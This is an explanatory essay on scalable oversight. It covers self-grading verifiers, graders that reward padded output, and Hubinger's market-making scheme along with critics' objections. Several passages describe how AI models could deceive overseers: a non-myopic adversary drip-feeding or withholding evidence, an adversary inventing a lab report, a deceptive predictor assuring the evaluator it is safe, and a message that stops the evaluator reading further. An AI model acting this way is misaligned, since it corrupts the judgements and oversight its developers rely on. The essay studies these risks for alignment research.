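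A grader also has to improve as the writer does. On 31 problems in both parts of the benchmark, models that wrote better proofs were better at rejecting flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But GPT-5.5, the best writer, also rejected nearly half of the valid proofs, mostly for harmless omissions or choices of notation, so skill at writing proofs did not ensure that a model could tell which errors matter.

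In mathematics, developers can also avoid relying on a learned grader for the final verdict. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses it to provide training labels for a verifier that reads ordinary proofs. In its test set, a proof counts as correct if its Lean version passes the computer's check and a reviewing model confirms that the two versions match. The computer cannot confirm the match, so this method still relies partly on a model.

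*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a later system that writes ordinary proofs, discards those that fail its own checks, and uses the rest as guides for writing proofs in Lean. The system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam with this method. If the model's grading misses an error, the resulting Lean proof will fail, so the mistake wastes time but does not lead to a false result.

### Agents that grade their own subtasks

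Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, apply self-grading to agents that divide up a task. Their agent plays text games, such as one where it must craft an item from parts it has to make first. It can delegate part of the work to a copy of itself, which can delegate in turn. A program can check whether the agent won the game, but in some of the games nothing directly shows whether a copy completed the subtask the agent invented for it.

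Before a copy starts, the agent writes a weighted list of criteria for success. It cannot change the list later, so it cannot fit the criteria to the copy's work. A separate run of the same model then scores the work against the criteria, and that score becomes the copy's reward. Unlike recursive reward modelling, this method divides up the task as well as its evaluation.

One model writes the criteria, does the work and grades it, so it could raise its scores by setting easy criteria. To prevent this, the researchers had copies of the model attempt the same subtask several times and used a program or an outside model to decide which attempts succeeded. They then rewarded the model for criteria that gave successful attempts higher scores than failed ones.

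This training made a large difference in the games where nothing directly checks the subtasks. Agents whose rewards came from untrained criteria won 51.1% of these games, about the same as agents trained on an outside judge's verdicts. Training the criteria raised the win rate to 60.3%, and adding a reward for dividing up tasks well raised it to 65.1%. The full method used the outside judge about a quarter as often as training on its verdicts did.

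In the crafting game, the researchers also tried adding a reward for criteria that spread the scores of different attempts further apart. This reward needed no outside check, but the success rate fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. Criteria that spread scores widely can still rank bad attempts above good ones.

Lyu and colleagues used one small model and two artificial sets of games, and a program always determined whether the agent had won. Their results support self-grading when something outside the model regularly corrects it. DeepSeek's last two rounds of labelling relied more on the models' own judgement.

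### Work without settled standards

Many of the tasks that recursive reward modelling is meant for have no equivalent of a correct proof, but the loophole that DeepSeek found exists there too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went badly. One reply offers sympathy and practical advice, and the other is cold. A model judge correctly prefers the first reply, but the reason it gives is that bullet points make the reply easier to read.

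An agent trained by such a judge may learn to write bullet points instead of sympathetic replies. Lai and colleagues trained agents with two judges that chose the better reply about equally often, 74.7% and 74.1% of the time on one set of comparisons. When the first judge chose correctly, its reasons were wrong in 59% of cases, compared with 40% for the second. The agent trained by the first judge got much worse while its reward kept rising, and the other agent improved. The judges probably differed in other ways too, but no one could have predicted the agents' different results from the judges' accuracy alone.

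Rewarding only the verdict can also make a judge's reasons worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a model to compare two replies on several criteria and then choose one. When they rewarded only the final choice, the model's accuracy on that choice rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They then added two training signals, one from example criteria and one from a separate model that judged one criterion at a time without seeing the final choice. Accuracy on individual criteria rose to 65.8%, and the final choices improved too.

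Checking a judge's reasons therefore seems to help outside mathematics. The harder problem is deciding which reasons are right. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro both to write the reference reasons and to decide whether a judge's reasons matched them. For one of their three sets of comparisons, Gemini summarised reviews written by people. For the other two, the data recorded only which reply people had preferred, so Gemini had to supply the reasons. A judge trained this way may learn Gemini's reasons for a preference instead of people's own.

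DeepSeek's labelling procedure also relies on the fact that a proof is correct if it has no errors and can be rejected for a single fatal one. Most other work can't be judged this way. A research proposal can have real weaknesses and still be the best available, and one that nobody can fault may be too cautious to fund. If each proposal received the lowest score that any confirmed criticism supported, most would score badly, and an agent trained on those scores would learn to avoid criticism instead of looking for good ideas. The expert scores would also be a problem, because researchers judging such proposals agreed barely more often than chance before discussing them.

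Even when judges can agree on an answer's faults, they may weigh them differently. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on lists of criteria made a model's answers to science questions more complete but also more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, although almost none of the answers it preferred met the criterion for avoiding redundancy. Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, did not rate the extra completeness as worth the length. A meta-verifier could confirm that an answer is repetitive, but that would not settle which judge was right.

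A grader that is too lenient can also make a model's output worse without anyone noticing. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured this by having a model explain the decisions of software that allows or blocks requests. They could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision. When they trained the model with a grader that did not penalise irrelevant facts, it padded its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. The grader's score reached 0.94, while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with an exact grader raised true quality to 0.87.

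The lenient grader did harm in all ten repetitions, though the amount of harm varied widely. For most open-ended work, nobody can calculate the true quality, so developers would see only the rising score. Meta-verification would not correct this kind of grader, because it checks the faults that a grader reports, and this grader did not report the padding.

Some open-ended work contains claims that a second model can check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies meta-verification to images and has the verifier mark where a fault lies instead of describing it. A simple rule can then check the marked location, and this worked better than textual explanations. A second model could also check whether a policy report misquotes a statistic or contradicts itself, but choosing between two sound reports would still depend on the evaluator's judgement.

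## Market-making: predicting what the evaluator will conclude

Where nobody can prove a piece of work right or wrong, developers may have to settle for what a careful person would think of it after hearing every relevant argument. Few people have time to hear them all, so market-making trains a model to predict what such a person would conclude. Hubinger proposed the method in *AI safety via market making* in June 2020. Its two main ideas, rewarding changes of mind and betting on a judge's opinion, predate the proposal.

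### Paying an untrusted expert

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a house has sound foundations, and the only person with the records is a surveyor the buyer distrusts. The buyer can verify any document the surveyor shows, but can't tell whether the surveyor is holding others back. The surveyor could probably make a case for either answer by choosing which documents to show. Offering a bonus for telling the truth doesn't help, because the buyer would have to know the truth to know when to pay.

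In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace proposes paying such an expert every time the client changes their mind within an agreed period. If the buyer believes the foundations are sound but the full records would convince them otherwise, the surveyor can earn another payment by handing over the remaining records. An expert who wants to earn as much as possible will therefore never stop at a conclusion that the remaining evidence would overturn, though they may withhold documents that make no difference to it.

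The client could cheat by changing their mind in private and refusing to admit it. Grace suggests tying the client's stated belief to a commitment. For example, the buyer might have to go through with the purchase if they officially believe the foundations are sound when the period ends. She thinks the scheme also works for questions about what someone ought to do. The expert doesn't need to understand or share the client's values, because the payments depend only on the client's changes of mind.

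However, these payments also reward experts for revealing information in pieces. A surveyor who knows about an alarming crack and the repair that fixed it can earn two payments by revealing one after the other, and nothing by revealing them together. According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano examined Grace's idea and eventually decided it was untenable, because an expert who plans ahead would split the information into ever smaller pieces to earn more. Market-making has to deal with the same problem.

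### Betting on a judge's opinion

Christiano proposed a way to settle arguments in *Of arguments and wagers*, which he wrote in 2014 and reposted in 2020. In his example, Alice thinks a higher minimum wage would be a cost-effective way to reduce poverty, Bob disagrees, and each hopes to win over a third person, Judy, who has much less time than they do. Judy can ask each to bet $100 that she would side with them after hearing all their arguments. If either refuses, she can declare the matter settled without hearing the arguments.

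Judy learns more from the odds they accept. Suppose Alice and Bob are each willing to risk $20 to win $10, which is a fair bet for someone with a two-thirds chance of convincing her. If Judy takes both bets, she pays the winner $10 and collects $20 from the loser, so she makes $10 whatever she decides. In Christiano's scheme, she keeps raising the stakes. Either Alice and Bob end up offering nearly the same odds, which Judy can use as her own estimate, or her guaranteed profit grows large enough to pay for the time spent hearing their arguments.

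This saves much more time if Alice and Bob can also bet on claims they make along the way. Christiano imagines them arguing about the number of trees in North America, a subject Judy knows nothing about. If Bob gives a total he knows is false, at least one of his figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico must be false too. Alice can challenge that figure, then his figure for one side of the Mississippi, and so on down to a single hill, where Judy can easily check who is right. Bob should foresee this and refuse to bet much on the false total, so Judy rarely has to check a hill.

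Christiano replaces the dollars with points that represent Judy's attention, perhaps one per minute. Anyone who runs out of points can make no more claims. To limit the role of luck, he suggests that if Alice and Bob make N similar claims, they should stake no more than 1/√N of all the points on each. With 100 claims, each bet can be up to a tenth of the points, so the bets can total ten times the attention Judy has available.

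Alice and Bob are betting on what Judy will believe about the number of trees, not on the number itself. This works well for trees because Judy can check a hill, but a bet on the minimum wage may never reduce to a question she can check so easily. Christiano designed the scheme for cases where very intelligent machines do the arguing and human attention is scarce.

### The procedure for a yes-or-no question

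In Hubinger's notation, the predictor is M, the adversary that tries to change its prediction is Adv, and the human evaluator is H. For a yes-or-no question, training goes like this:

1. M reads the question and any arguments so far, then states p_t, its prediction in round t of the probability that H will finally give to "yes".
2. Adv writes the argument that it expects to move M's next prediction furthest, in either direction.
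3. M reads the new argument and makes its next prediction. The two models repeat this until M's predictions stop changing or they reach a set number of rounds.
4. H reads all the arguments and states a final probability, p*.

M's loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the cross-entropy between its prediction and H's final answer:

−p* × log(p_t) − (1 − p*) × log(1 − p_t)

For any given p*, the loss is smallest when p_t equals p*. If M cannot predict exactly what H will conclude, its best prediction is the average of the possibilities. For example, if H is equally likely to end up at 0.90 or 0.30, M should predict 0.60. M should also predict 0.60 if H is certain to end up at 0.60, so the prediction alone does not show whether H will be hesitant or is just hard to predict.

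Adv's reward for an argument is the distance by which it moves the prediction:

|p_(t+1) − p_t|

After the last argument, either M makes one more prediction or H's final answer takes its place in the formula.

H's single answer at the end provides the training signal for M's predictions in every round. Adv's reward normally depends only on M, so Adv can earn a reward with an argument that would not persuade H, as long as M predicts that it would. But that wrong prediction raises M's loss, so M learns to ignore such arguments.

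After training, the developers keep M and discard Adv. Hubinger does not expect Adv to be very useful by then, because its training target keeps changing as M learns to take its arguments into account. M answers new questions alone, by predicting what H would think after hearing the arguments. M's predictions are themselves the answers people want, unlike a reward model's predictions, which are used to train another model.

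### One question in four rounds

Suppose H is a museum curator who wants to know whether a certain seventeenth-century artist made a painting. M and Adv have studied the scans, laboratory reports and archives. H's final answer, after reading all four arguments, is 0.80. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Round | M's prediction | Adv's argument | M's next prediction | Adv's reward | M's loss |
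|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | The paint contains a blue pigment first made after the artist's death | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.20 | The blue is only in a corner that a restorer repainted | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | An inventory of the artist's house lists a picture of this subject and size | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.80 | The signature is in an unusual place | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |

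Adv argues against the attribution in round one and for it in round two because those directions let it move M further. M's prediction in round two has the largest loss because it treated the pigment evidence as sound and did not account for the rebuttal. Even the correct prediction in round four has a loss of 0.50, the lowest possible when H remains 20% unsure.

From this run, M can learn that a suspicious pigment matters less when a painting has been restored. A better-trained M would start at 0.80 because it would already account for both the pigment and the restoration, and none of Adv's four arguments would then change its prediction. M therefore has to account for arguments before Adv makes them. To do this, it needs roughly the same information as Adv and must also predict how H responds to that information.

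Hubinger does not specify how small a change in the prediction should end the loop. If developers stopped at the first change below 0.10, the loop in the painting example would end after the third argument, which moves the prediction by 0.05.

### The market analogy

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares in the answer to a question. A "yes" share pays $1 if the answer is yes, and a "no" share pays $1 if it is no. At a price of 0.60, a "yes" share costs 60 cents and a "no" share costs 40 cents. Hubinger considers a trader who can influence the answer and whose purchases are too small to affect the price.

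Suppose the question is whether H will finally answer yes, and a trader knows an argument that would lower the probability of this to 0.30. The trader buys "no" shares at 40 cents and then makes the argument. The shares are now worth 70 cents each, so the trader has earned 75 cents for every dollar spent. Another trader, whose argument would raise the probability to 0.80, buys "yes" shares at 60 cents that become worth 80, and earns 33 cents per dollar. In general, if the price is p and the trader can bring the probability to q, each dollar becomes worth the larger of

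q / p and (1 − q) / (1 − p)

A trader therefore profits most from an argument that moves the probability far from the current price. Adv has a similar incentive but a simpler reward. At a price of 0.60, a trader would earn 50 cents per dollar by lowering the probability to 0.40 and 33 cents by raising it to 0.80, while Adv would earn 0.20 for either. The difference is much larger when the price is near 0 or 1. Lowering the probability from 0.95 to 0.75 would earn a trader $4 per dollar, but Adv would still earn only 0.20.

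If the price of such a market stays at 0.80, presumably no trader knows an argument that would move H's opinion much, because anyone who did could profit by trading on it. Hubinger concludes that a stable price is roughly the probability H would assign after hearing every possible argument, even if nobody has made them all. He calls this "a sort of reflective equilibrium". M acts as the market maker, a dealer who always quotes a price, and Adv acts as the trader.

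During training, M and Adv receive only the scores from the two formulas and don't buy or sell anything. The training loop also ends after a limited number of rounds, while real markets stay open. Hubinger argues that if the loop always runs until M's predictions settle, no single further argument should change them much, since Adv would have used it already.

The price predicts what H will believe about who painted the picture, and neither formula contains a term for who actually painted it. If Adv's inventory were a forgery that convinced the curator, 0.80 would be the correct prediction for M even if the painting were a fake. Market-making can therefore give people true answers only to the extent that hearing more arguments leads them to the truth.

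### Why the adversary must be myopic

In Hubinger's scheme, Adv must be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for the reward for its current argument. Otherwise it may release its information in small pieces, as Christiano feared Grace's expert would.

Suppose Adv can present two facts in favour of "yes" and two against. Each favourable fact multiplies the odds of a "yes" by nine, and each unfavourable one divides them by nine. M's prediction starts at 0.50 and does not yet account for what Adv will present next.

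| Adv's behaviour | M's successive predictions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Presents both favourable facts together, then both unfavourable ones | 0.50, 0.99, 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Alternates between favourable and unfavourable facts, one at a time | 0.50, 0.90, 0.50, 0.90, 0.50 | 1.60 |

The alternating Adv earns more because the same fact moves a prediction much further from 0.50 than from 0.90. A myopic Adv would still present both favourable facts together, since this earns 0.49 in the first round and a single fact earns only 0.40. An Adv that planned ahead would accept the smaller first reward to earn more in later rounds. If the loop then stopped after two rounds, H would have read only half the evidence.

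M can go wrong by planning ahead too. Its lowest possible loss is 0.50 if H ends up at 0.80, but only 0.06 if H ends up at 0.99. M would therefore benefit from making H more certain, whether or not the evidence justified it. It has some influence over this because Adv chooses its next argument in response to M's predictions. An M that optimized for later rounds might make a bad prediction to provoke an argument that left H with no doubts. Hubinger wants M to predict as if its predictions had no effect on what happens, and warns that training a model purely to predict does not guarantee this.

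Hubinger describes the need for myopia as "more of a feature than a bug", because he thinks almost every proposal for training safe AI needs some form of it. In amplification, for example, a model trained to imitate a person might, without myopia, learn to act in ways that make the person who consults it easier to predict.

### Checking one step or a whole episode

The kind of myopia a scheme needs depends on when its models receive their reward. In market-making, Adv receives a reward for each argument, so developers can require it to ignore everything after the present step. In debate, the reward comes from the judge's verdict at the end, so a good debater has to plan several statements ahead, and developers can only require it to ignore everything after the present debate, which is one training episode.

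A debater that cares about more than one episode might deceive its developers by behaving well during training so that they deploy it, then pursuing its own aims. To rule this out, the developers would have to determine how far ahead the debater plans. Hubinger thinks this would be very difficult, since a plan that ends with the current debate may look much like one that continues beyond it.

Market-making only requires developers to determine whether a model plans more than one step ahead. Hubinger expects this to be considerably easier than checking that a model stays within a longer limit, just as a ban on alcohol is easier to enforce than a limit of two drinks. He considers this the most important advantage of market-making over debate for preventing deceptive models.

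But this advantage depends on recognising planning inside a neural network. A language model might plan within a single step, for instance by choosing the first sentence of a long argument to set up the last. A check would have to distinguish this harmless planning from an attempt to influence later rounds, so checking might be harder than Hubinger suggests. When readers of the post asked how he would ensure myopia, he acknowledged that nobody knew whether his proposed checks would work.

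### Open-ended questions

Hubinger points out that a model that only answers yes or no, without explanation, might not be very useful, especially since some of its answers will be wrong. He therefore extends the scheme to questions that H answers in words. M now assigns a probability to every text that H might write as a final answer, instead of giving a single probability. Language models can already do this, because they generate text by assigning probabilities to what comes next.

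M's loss is now −log of the probability it gave to H's actual answer. Adv's reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly M's old prediction would serve as a prediction of its new one. For each possible answer, the formula takes

new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

and adds up the results. Suppose the curator asks who painted the picture, and only three answers are possible.

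| Answer | M's old prediction | M's new prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The artist | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A pupil of the artist | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| A later forger | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Adv earns about 0.59 for the argument that caused this change. If H names the pupil in the end, M's loss is 1.61 for its old prediction and 0.36 for its new one.

This measure rewards Adv more for raising the probability of an answer that M had almost ruled out. With only two possible answers, raising the probability of one from 0.01 to 0.50 earns Adv about 1.61, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.74 earns 0.53, even though both increases are 49 percentage points. In this respect, the open-ended version is closer to a real market, where traders profit most by overturning a price that reflected high confidence.

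One weakness is that M predicts H's exact words. "A pupil of the artist" and "one of the artist's students" count as different answers, so Adv could earn a reward by changing only how H would phrase a conclusion. Developers could reduce this by having H choose from a list or by grouping answers with the same meaning, but they would then have to decide which differences matter.

### Questioning earlier versions of the adversary

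Adv can lie. Suppose M's prediction about the painting is 0.80, and Adv invents a laboratory report that lowers it to 0.30. To discourage this, Hubinger attaches to each argument a copy of the version of Adv that wrote it. In the next round, Adv can look for signs that this copy knew the report was false, either by questioning it or by using interpretability tools to examine what happens inside it.

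If Adv exposes the lie, H will disregard the report and M's prediction should return to about 0.80. The exposure therefore earns Adv 0.50, just as the lie did, so Adv is still rewarded for lying at this stage of training. Later, once M has learned that Adv exposes its own lies and that they do not affect H's final answer, M's prediction stays at 0.80 when it receives the report. Adv is then deterred from lying because the lie earns it nothing.

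This is a clever use of a model that doesn't have to defend its earlier arguments, but it only works if Adv reliably catches its own lies. If Adv catches half of them, M's best prediction after a suspicious report is between 0.30 and 0.80, and Adv is still rewarded for lying. Hubinger says the method should deter lies that Adv would catch, and hopes that this will be all of them. The method also doesn't stop Adv from making false arguments that it mistakes for true ones.

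### Using the predictor to oversee both models

Questioning Adv does not reveal whether M is deceptive, and deception in M matters more because M is the model people will use. Hubinger therefore adds another term to M's loss, which is H's estimate of the probability that M is not myopic. H can ask M for help in making this estimate. If H thinks M is 30% likely to be planning ahead, M's loss increases by 0.30 in that round.

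Adv's reward includes a similar term. Suppose Adv's argument moves the prediction by 0.40, but H, with M's help, thinks there is a 50% chance that Adv is planning ahead. If the two terms have equal weight, Adv receives a penalty of 0.10 instead of a reward of 0.40.

For this to work, M has to learn to answer questions about oversight, so Hubinger wants its training to include many of them. As M gets better at predicting what H would conclude about these questions, it should become a more useful assistant. This resembles recursive reward modelling, except that the assistant is also one of the models being examined.

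M therefore helps to decide whether M is safe. If M is already deceptive, it can tell H that nothing is wrong, and the added term rewards it for doing so. Hubinger hopes H will detect planning as soon as it begins to develop, while M is still honest enough to help. The checks would have to start early in training and be sensitive enough to catch the first signs of planning. Developers could also use a separate model as the overseer, but they would then have to make sure it was safe too.

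### Comparison with debate

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes market-making as a variant of debate. Unlike debate, it needs only one arguing model, because Adv can take either side and change sides between rounds. In the painting example, one debater would probably have presented the pigment and the other the restoration, whereas Adv presented both.

Hubinger argues that market-making has an advantage over debate on questions with more than two possible answers. A debate gives the judge the best arguments for the two most convincing positions, but Adv earns a reward for raising any position that M has not taken into account. If one debater attributed the work to the artist and the other to a later forger, neither would have a reason to make the best case for a pupil. Adv would present that case if it moved M's prediction further than anything else.

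This advantage disappears on yes-or-no questions, which have only two positions. Even on open-ended questions, H reads only as many arguments as there are rounds. Every persuasive position therefore counts only if M is trained until no argument that Adv can find will change M's predictions. Hubinger thought market-making probably gave a better result than debate because it is not limited to two sides, but he told a reader that he did not believe this very strongly. He valued the scheme mainly as a way of getting a similar result from models that are myopic at every step.

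In both schemes, people may find a false argument more convincing than any true one. In market-making, the predictions may also never settle. Debate may be able to handle harder questions than market-making with the same number of arguments. Hubinger later let Adv refer to M's answers to other questions, partly to close this gap.

Market-making also requires developers to keep two models safe, while one model can play both sides of a debate. Developers could add an overseer like Hubinger's to debate too, so the overseer is not an advantage of market-making alone. The easier check for myopia might still justify the extra model, if developers can make the check work.

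Hubinger expected that developers could train both M and Adv by fine-tuning existing language models. He wanted to find out first whether the resulting M would predict people's considered opinions better than the original language model. M would answer questions but not act on its own. He thought such a model would be enough if people mainly wanted advanced AI for intellectual work, such as advising company executives or helping AI researchers.

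## Whether the prediction settles on the truth

Market-making could fail to give people true answers in two ways. First, H may reach a false conclusion even after hearing every argument, and a perfect M would then predict that false conclusion. Second, training may never produce an M that predicts H's conclusion. Readers raised both problems in the discussion under *AI safety via market making*. The most detailed objections came from Rohin Shah, whom the podcast TalkRL introduces as a research scientist at DeepMind and editor of the Alignment Newsletter.

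### Adding eight numbers

Shah's first test problem is a sum that is too long for H. Both models know all N numbers, but H can add only two at a time, and each argument can state only one such addition. Suppose the numbers are 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, which add up to 31.

In a debate, an opponent can expose a false total in a few steps. If a dishonest debater claims 33, it must also give a sum for each half of the list. It gives 9 for the first four numbers, which is right, and 24 for the last four. The opponent challenges the 24, so the dishonest debater splits it into 16 for the pair 5 and 9, and 8 for the pair 2 and 6. The opponent challenges the 16, and H can see that 5 and 9 make 14. The number of splits grows with the logarithm of N, so three are enough for eight numbers and ten are enough for 1,024.

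H never had to check the first four numbers, because the opponent did not dispute them. In market-making, H has no opponent to rely on and no reason to believe Adv about the sum of half the list, so Adv has to go through every addition. That takes seven arguments for eight numbers and 1,023 for 1,024. Shah described this gap between the schemes in terms of complexity classes. The problem is with M's target, because an H who has seen too few additions will give a wrong total however well M predicts it.

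Hubinger replied that Adv needs only one argument if it can quote M's answers to other questions. In his solution, H accepts just two kinds of argument:

- A list with one number adds up to that number.
- A longer list adds up to the sum of M's answers for its two halves.

| List | M's answers for the two halves | Addition that H checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 9 | 5 and 9 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 5, 9, 2, 6 | 14 and 8 | 14 + 8 = 22 |
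| All eight numbers | 9 and 22 | 9 + 22 = 31 |

Hubinger showed by induction that M must be right about every list if Adv has no argument left that would change M's prediction. If M were wrong about a one-number list, Adv could earn a reward by pointing to the number. If M is right about all shorter lists, the only argument H will accept about a longer one leads to the correct total, so M must predict that total.

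### Answers that support each other

Shah objected that H now has to trust M on questions that H cannot check, while M is still learning. Suppose M wrongly gives 24 as the sum of the last four numbers. Adv can quote this answer to H. H then correctly adds 9 and 24, and this conclusion trains M to answer 33 for the whole list.

Further training can correct this mistake because each sum depends only on shorter ones, down to single numbers that H can read. Shah saw no guarantee that other questions would have this structure. In his example, Adv defends "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting M's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defends that answer by quoting M's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Anyone would notice the error with numbers this small, but Shah had in mind equations so long that H could check the step from one to the other without being able to check either equation.

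The same thing can happen with the eight numbers if H also accepts subtraction. Suppose M answers 33 for the whole list and 24 for the last four numbers. Adv can support the 33 by adding 9 and 24, and the 24 by subtracting 9 from 33. H finds no mistake in either calculation, and neither gives M a reason to change its predictions, so they are stable even though both answers are too high by two.

Another reader thought that Adv would break such circles itself. In the next round, it could earn a reward by showing that 5 + 9 = 14, that 2 + 6 = 8 and that the last four numbers therefore add up to 22. H should find this more convincing than the subtraction, especially if H knows that a partly trained M is more reliable on shorter sums. Correct answers would then spread from short lists to long ones. But the reader conceded that this is less natural outside computation, where it may not be obvious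 which questions are simpler. For instance, it is hard to identify simpler versions of a question about immigration policy.

Hubinger believed that H could in theory avoid circular arguments on any question a computer could answer. Shah compared this to the claim that H could in theory write down a perfect reward, which doesn't help a real person. Still, he thought it plausible that in practice some other argument would always break the circle, because there are usually many ways to argue for the truth and M would have to be wrong in the same way on all of them. He and Hubinger both wanted to see experiments.

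Amplification has a similar weakness. In another of Shah's examples, a person who has to work out 100 + 100 asks a second person for 2 × 100. The second asks a third for 100 + 100, and so on. The last person in the chain has nobody left to ask and says 150, and lengthening the chain does not improve the answer. Shah thought debate was safer in this respect because an opponent can point out a circular argument, as long as the whole circle fits within the debate.

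Even without circles, M's mistakes can add up. One reader noted that M is more likely to have made a mistake in some part of a longer list. The total of eight numbers depends on 15 answers, counting those for single numbers, pairs, halves and the whole list. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and no mistakes are corrected or cancel out, the total is right about 86% of the time. For 64 numbers, which require 127 answers, this falls to 28%. Hubinger replied that his proof assumes unlimited training data. It therefore shows that the target is correct for sums, but not that a real M would get close to it.

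### Counting heads

Shah's second problem is that training might not settle at all. Suppose someone flips N coins, and the question is how many landed heads. M and Adv can see every coin, but H sees only the ones that Adv reveals, one per argument. H answers with the number of heads seen so far plus half the number of hidden coins, which is sensible if Adv reveals coins at random.

Suppose 520 of 1,000 coins are heads and Adv can make ten arguments, each revealing one coin. H's estimate starts at 500, rises by 0.5 for each head and falls by 0.5 for each tail, so H will finish between 495 and 505. If Adv reveals random coins, M's best opening prediction is 500.2, even though M has access to the true number, 520. Each coin moves M's prediction by about 0.5, so Adv earns a reward in every round.

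If Adv can make enough arguments to reveal every coin, M's prediction can settle on the true answer, though this isn't guaranteed. Suppose five of eight coins are heads and Adv can make eight arguments. If Adv reveals a new coin each time, H's final answer is 5. M learns to predict 5 from the start, so its prediction never moves and Adv earns nothing.

Shah pointed out that Adv could do better by revealing a random coin in some rounds and saying nothing in others. If it stays silent half the time, H sees four coins on average, and M's best opening prediction is 4.5. A coin in the first round then moves the prediction by 0.25, and silence moves it by about 0.06. Adv earns something again, but M no longer gives the true answer. Adv therefore earns least when M is right at once, which is the outcome people want, so it is unclear why training would stay there. Shah guessed that M would not learn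 to report the truth even with unlimited data and model size.

Hubinger replied that an Adv that behaves this way is not myopic in the sense he needs. His myopic Adv takes M as it is and chooses whatever moves M's prediction most. An Adv that stays silent because this policy will have taught M to expect silence is considering how its policy affects M's training. Hubinger compared his version to causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. He wanted to exclude the non-myopic Adv's kind of reasoning everywhere, not just in market-making, because he thought a model that used it could deceive its developers even if it cared only about its present reward.

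The coin example can go wrong even with Hubinger's version. Suppose M's prediction assumes that Adv will reveal a coin in each of the eight rounds. If Adv reveals nothing in the first round, H will miss one coin, and M will lower its prediction from 5 to about 4.88 if it accounts for this. Adv then gets a reward of 0.12 for silence, but would have got nothing for revealing a coin, so an Adv that treats M as fixed would choose silence. A few spare rounds would remove the reward for silence, because Adv could still reveal all the coins later, but disclosure would still get no reward, so training would not favour it.

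Shah also noted that Adv's training does not correspond to any standard problem with a known solution. Adv is supposed to maximize only its current reward, but each argument it makes changes the situation in which it makes the next one. He thought one could prove that models trained against each other in debate reach an equilibrium, because each one's gain is the other's loss.

The difficulty extends beyond coins. Shah observed that no single prediction can be stable if Adv can always find an argument that would lead H to a different answer. Suppose Adv can make only one of two arguments, one that would leave H at 0.90 and one that would leave H at 0.10. If M predicts 0.90, Adv uses the second argument, and if M predicts 0.10, Adv uses the first. The only stable outcome is for Adv to choose at random and for M to predict 0.50, a prediction that reflects Adv's unpredictability rather than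 the evidence.

Even for the sum of eight numbers, the prediction can become unstable if H considers other kinds of argument. In a variation on one of Shah's examples, Adv claims that it picked two of the numbers at random, got 9 and 6, and therefore estimates a total of 60. It actually chose the two largest. If this argument changes H's answer even slightly, Adv has an incentive to use it. Hubinger replied that Adv would gain nothing in the long run if another argument could change H's mind back, since M would learn to predict that. For example, Adv might quote M's answer to whether H should believe the claim about random numbers. This again requires H to trust M.

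### Convincing errors and unread arguments

Other objections would apply even if training worked perfectly. Hubinger thought, for example, that H might still find a false argument more convincing than any true one, even after hearing every possible counterargument. If H believes that a coin is more likely to land tails after five heads in a row, and no explanation can change H's mind, a more capable M would only predict this mistake more accurately. Questioning earlier versions of Adv doesn't help either, since H can be wrong without anyone having lied.

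A commenter called Ofer described an argument that changes H's answer and stops H from reading further. Suppose M's prediction is 0.80 and Adv writes a message that would bring H down to 0.05 and persuade H to ignore everything after it. Adv earns 0.75 for this message. Normally, Adv could earn another 0.75 in the next round by exposing the trick, but H would never read the exposure, so M correctly predicts that the exposure would have no effect. The predictions stop changing, as they would if H had weighed all the arguments. Another reader imagined a cruder version in which H obeys the message "Run out of the room!"

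Ofer set training problems aside, so this too is an objection to the target. He noted that it seems to apply to debate as well. Developers could discard any run in which H had not read everything, which would deal with the person who leaves the room. But a message might also persuade H to read the remaining arguments without taking them seriously, and that would be much harder to detect.

### Questions that need longer reflection

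Wei Dai, who had also questioned whether evaluators' judgement is reliable enough for recursive reward modelling, asked what M would do with a question that takes H far longer to think through than any M was trained on. His example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have thought about this for hundreds of years and, in his view, are still far from a settled answer. For instance, they don't fully understand whether voting is rational or what stops harmful ideas from spreading widely when speech is free.

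If training always ends after a fixed number of rounds, M learns to predict what H would think at that point. On a question like this one, H's opinion would then depend largely on H's background and psychology, so M would be trained toward the wrong target. Wei Dai thought this would do less harm if H stayed uncertain until all the arguments had been made, but doubted that most people could.

Hubinger instead wanted training to continue until M's predictions settle. That gives M a better target, H's settled opinion, but M may not learn to predict it on harder questions. Suppose H's opinion settles within ten rounds on every training question. An M that predicts H's opinion after 20 rounds then has the same loss as one that predicts H's settled opinion. The two would differ only on a question that takes longer, perhaps thousands of rounds, and people would already be relying on M when such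 a question came up. Hubinger classed this as a failure of training rather than of the target, though he found the distinction murky.

He didn't claim to know what M would do in such a case, but he guessed that scaling up current methods would produce a model that tried to deceive people. If M was not deceptive, he expected it to pursue some odd substitute for H's settled opinion. Even if M tried to predict what H would think after more rounds, he suspected its prediction would be something like an average of H's opinions after different numbers of rounds.

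Wei Dai worried about urgent decisions with lasting consequences, such as whether to join a system of government run by AI or how to respond to extortion by a hostile superintelligence. Hubinger agreed that this deserved serious attention. He hoped people could put off irreversible decisions until they understood more, though he recognised this might not be possible.

### Predictions that change the outcome

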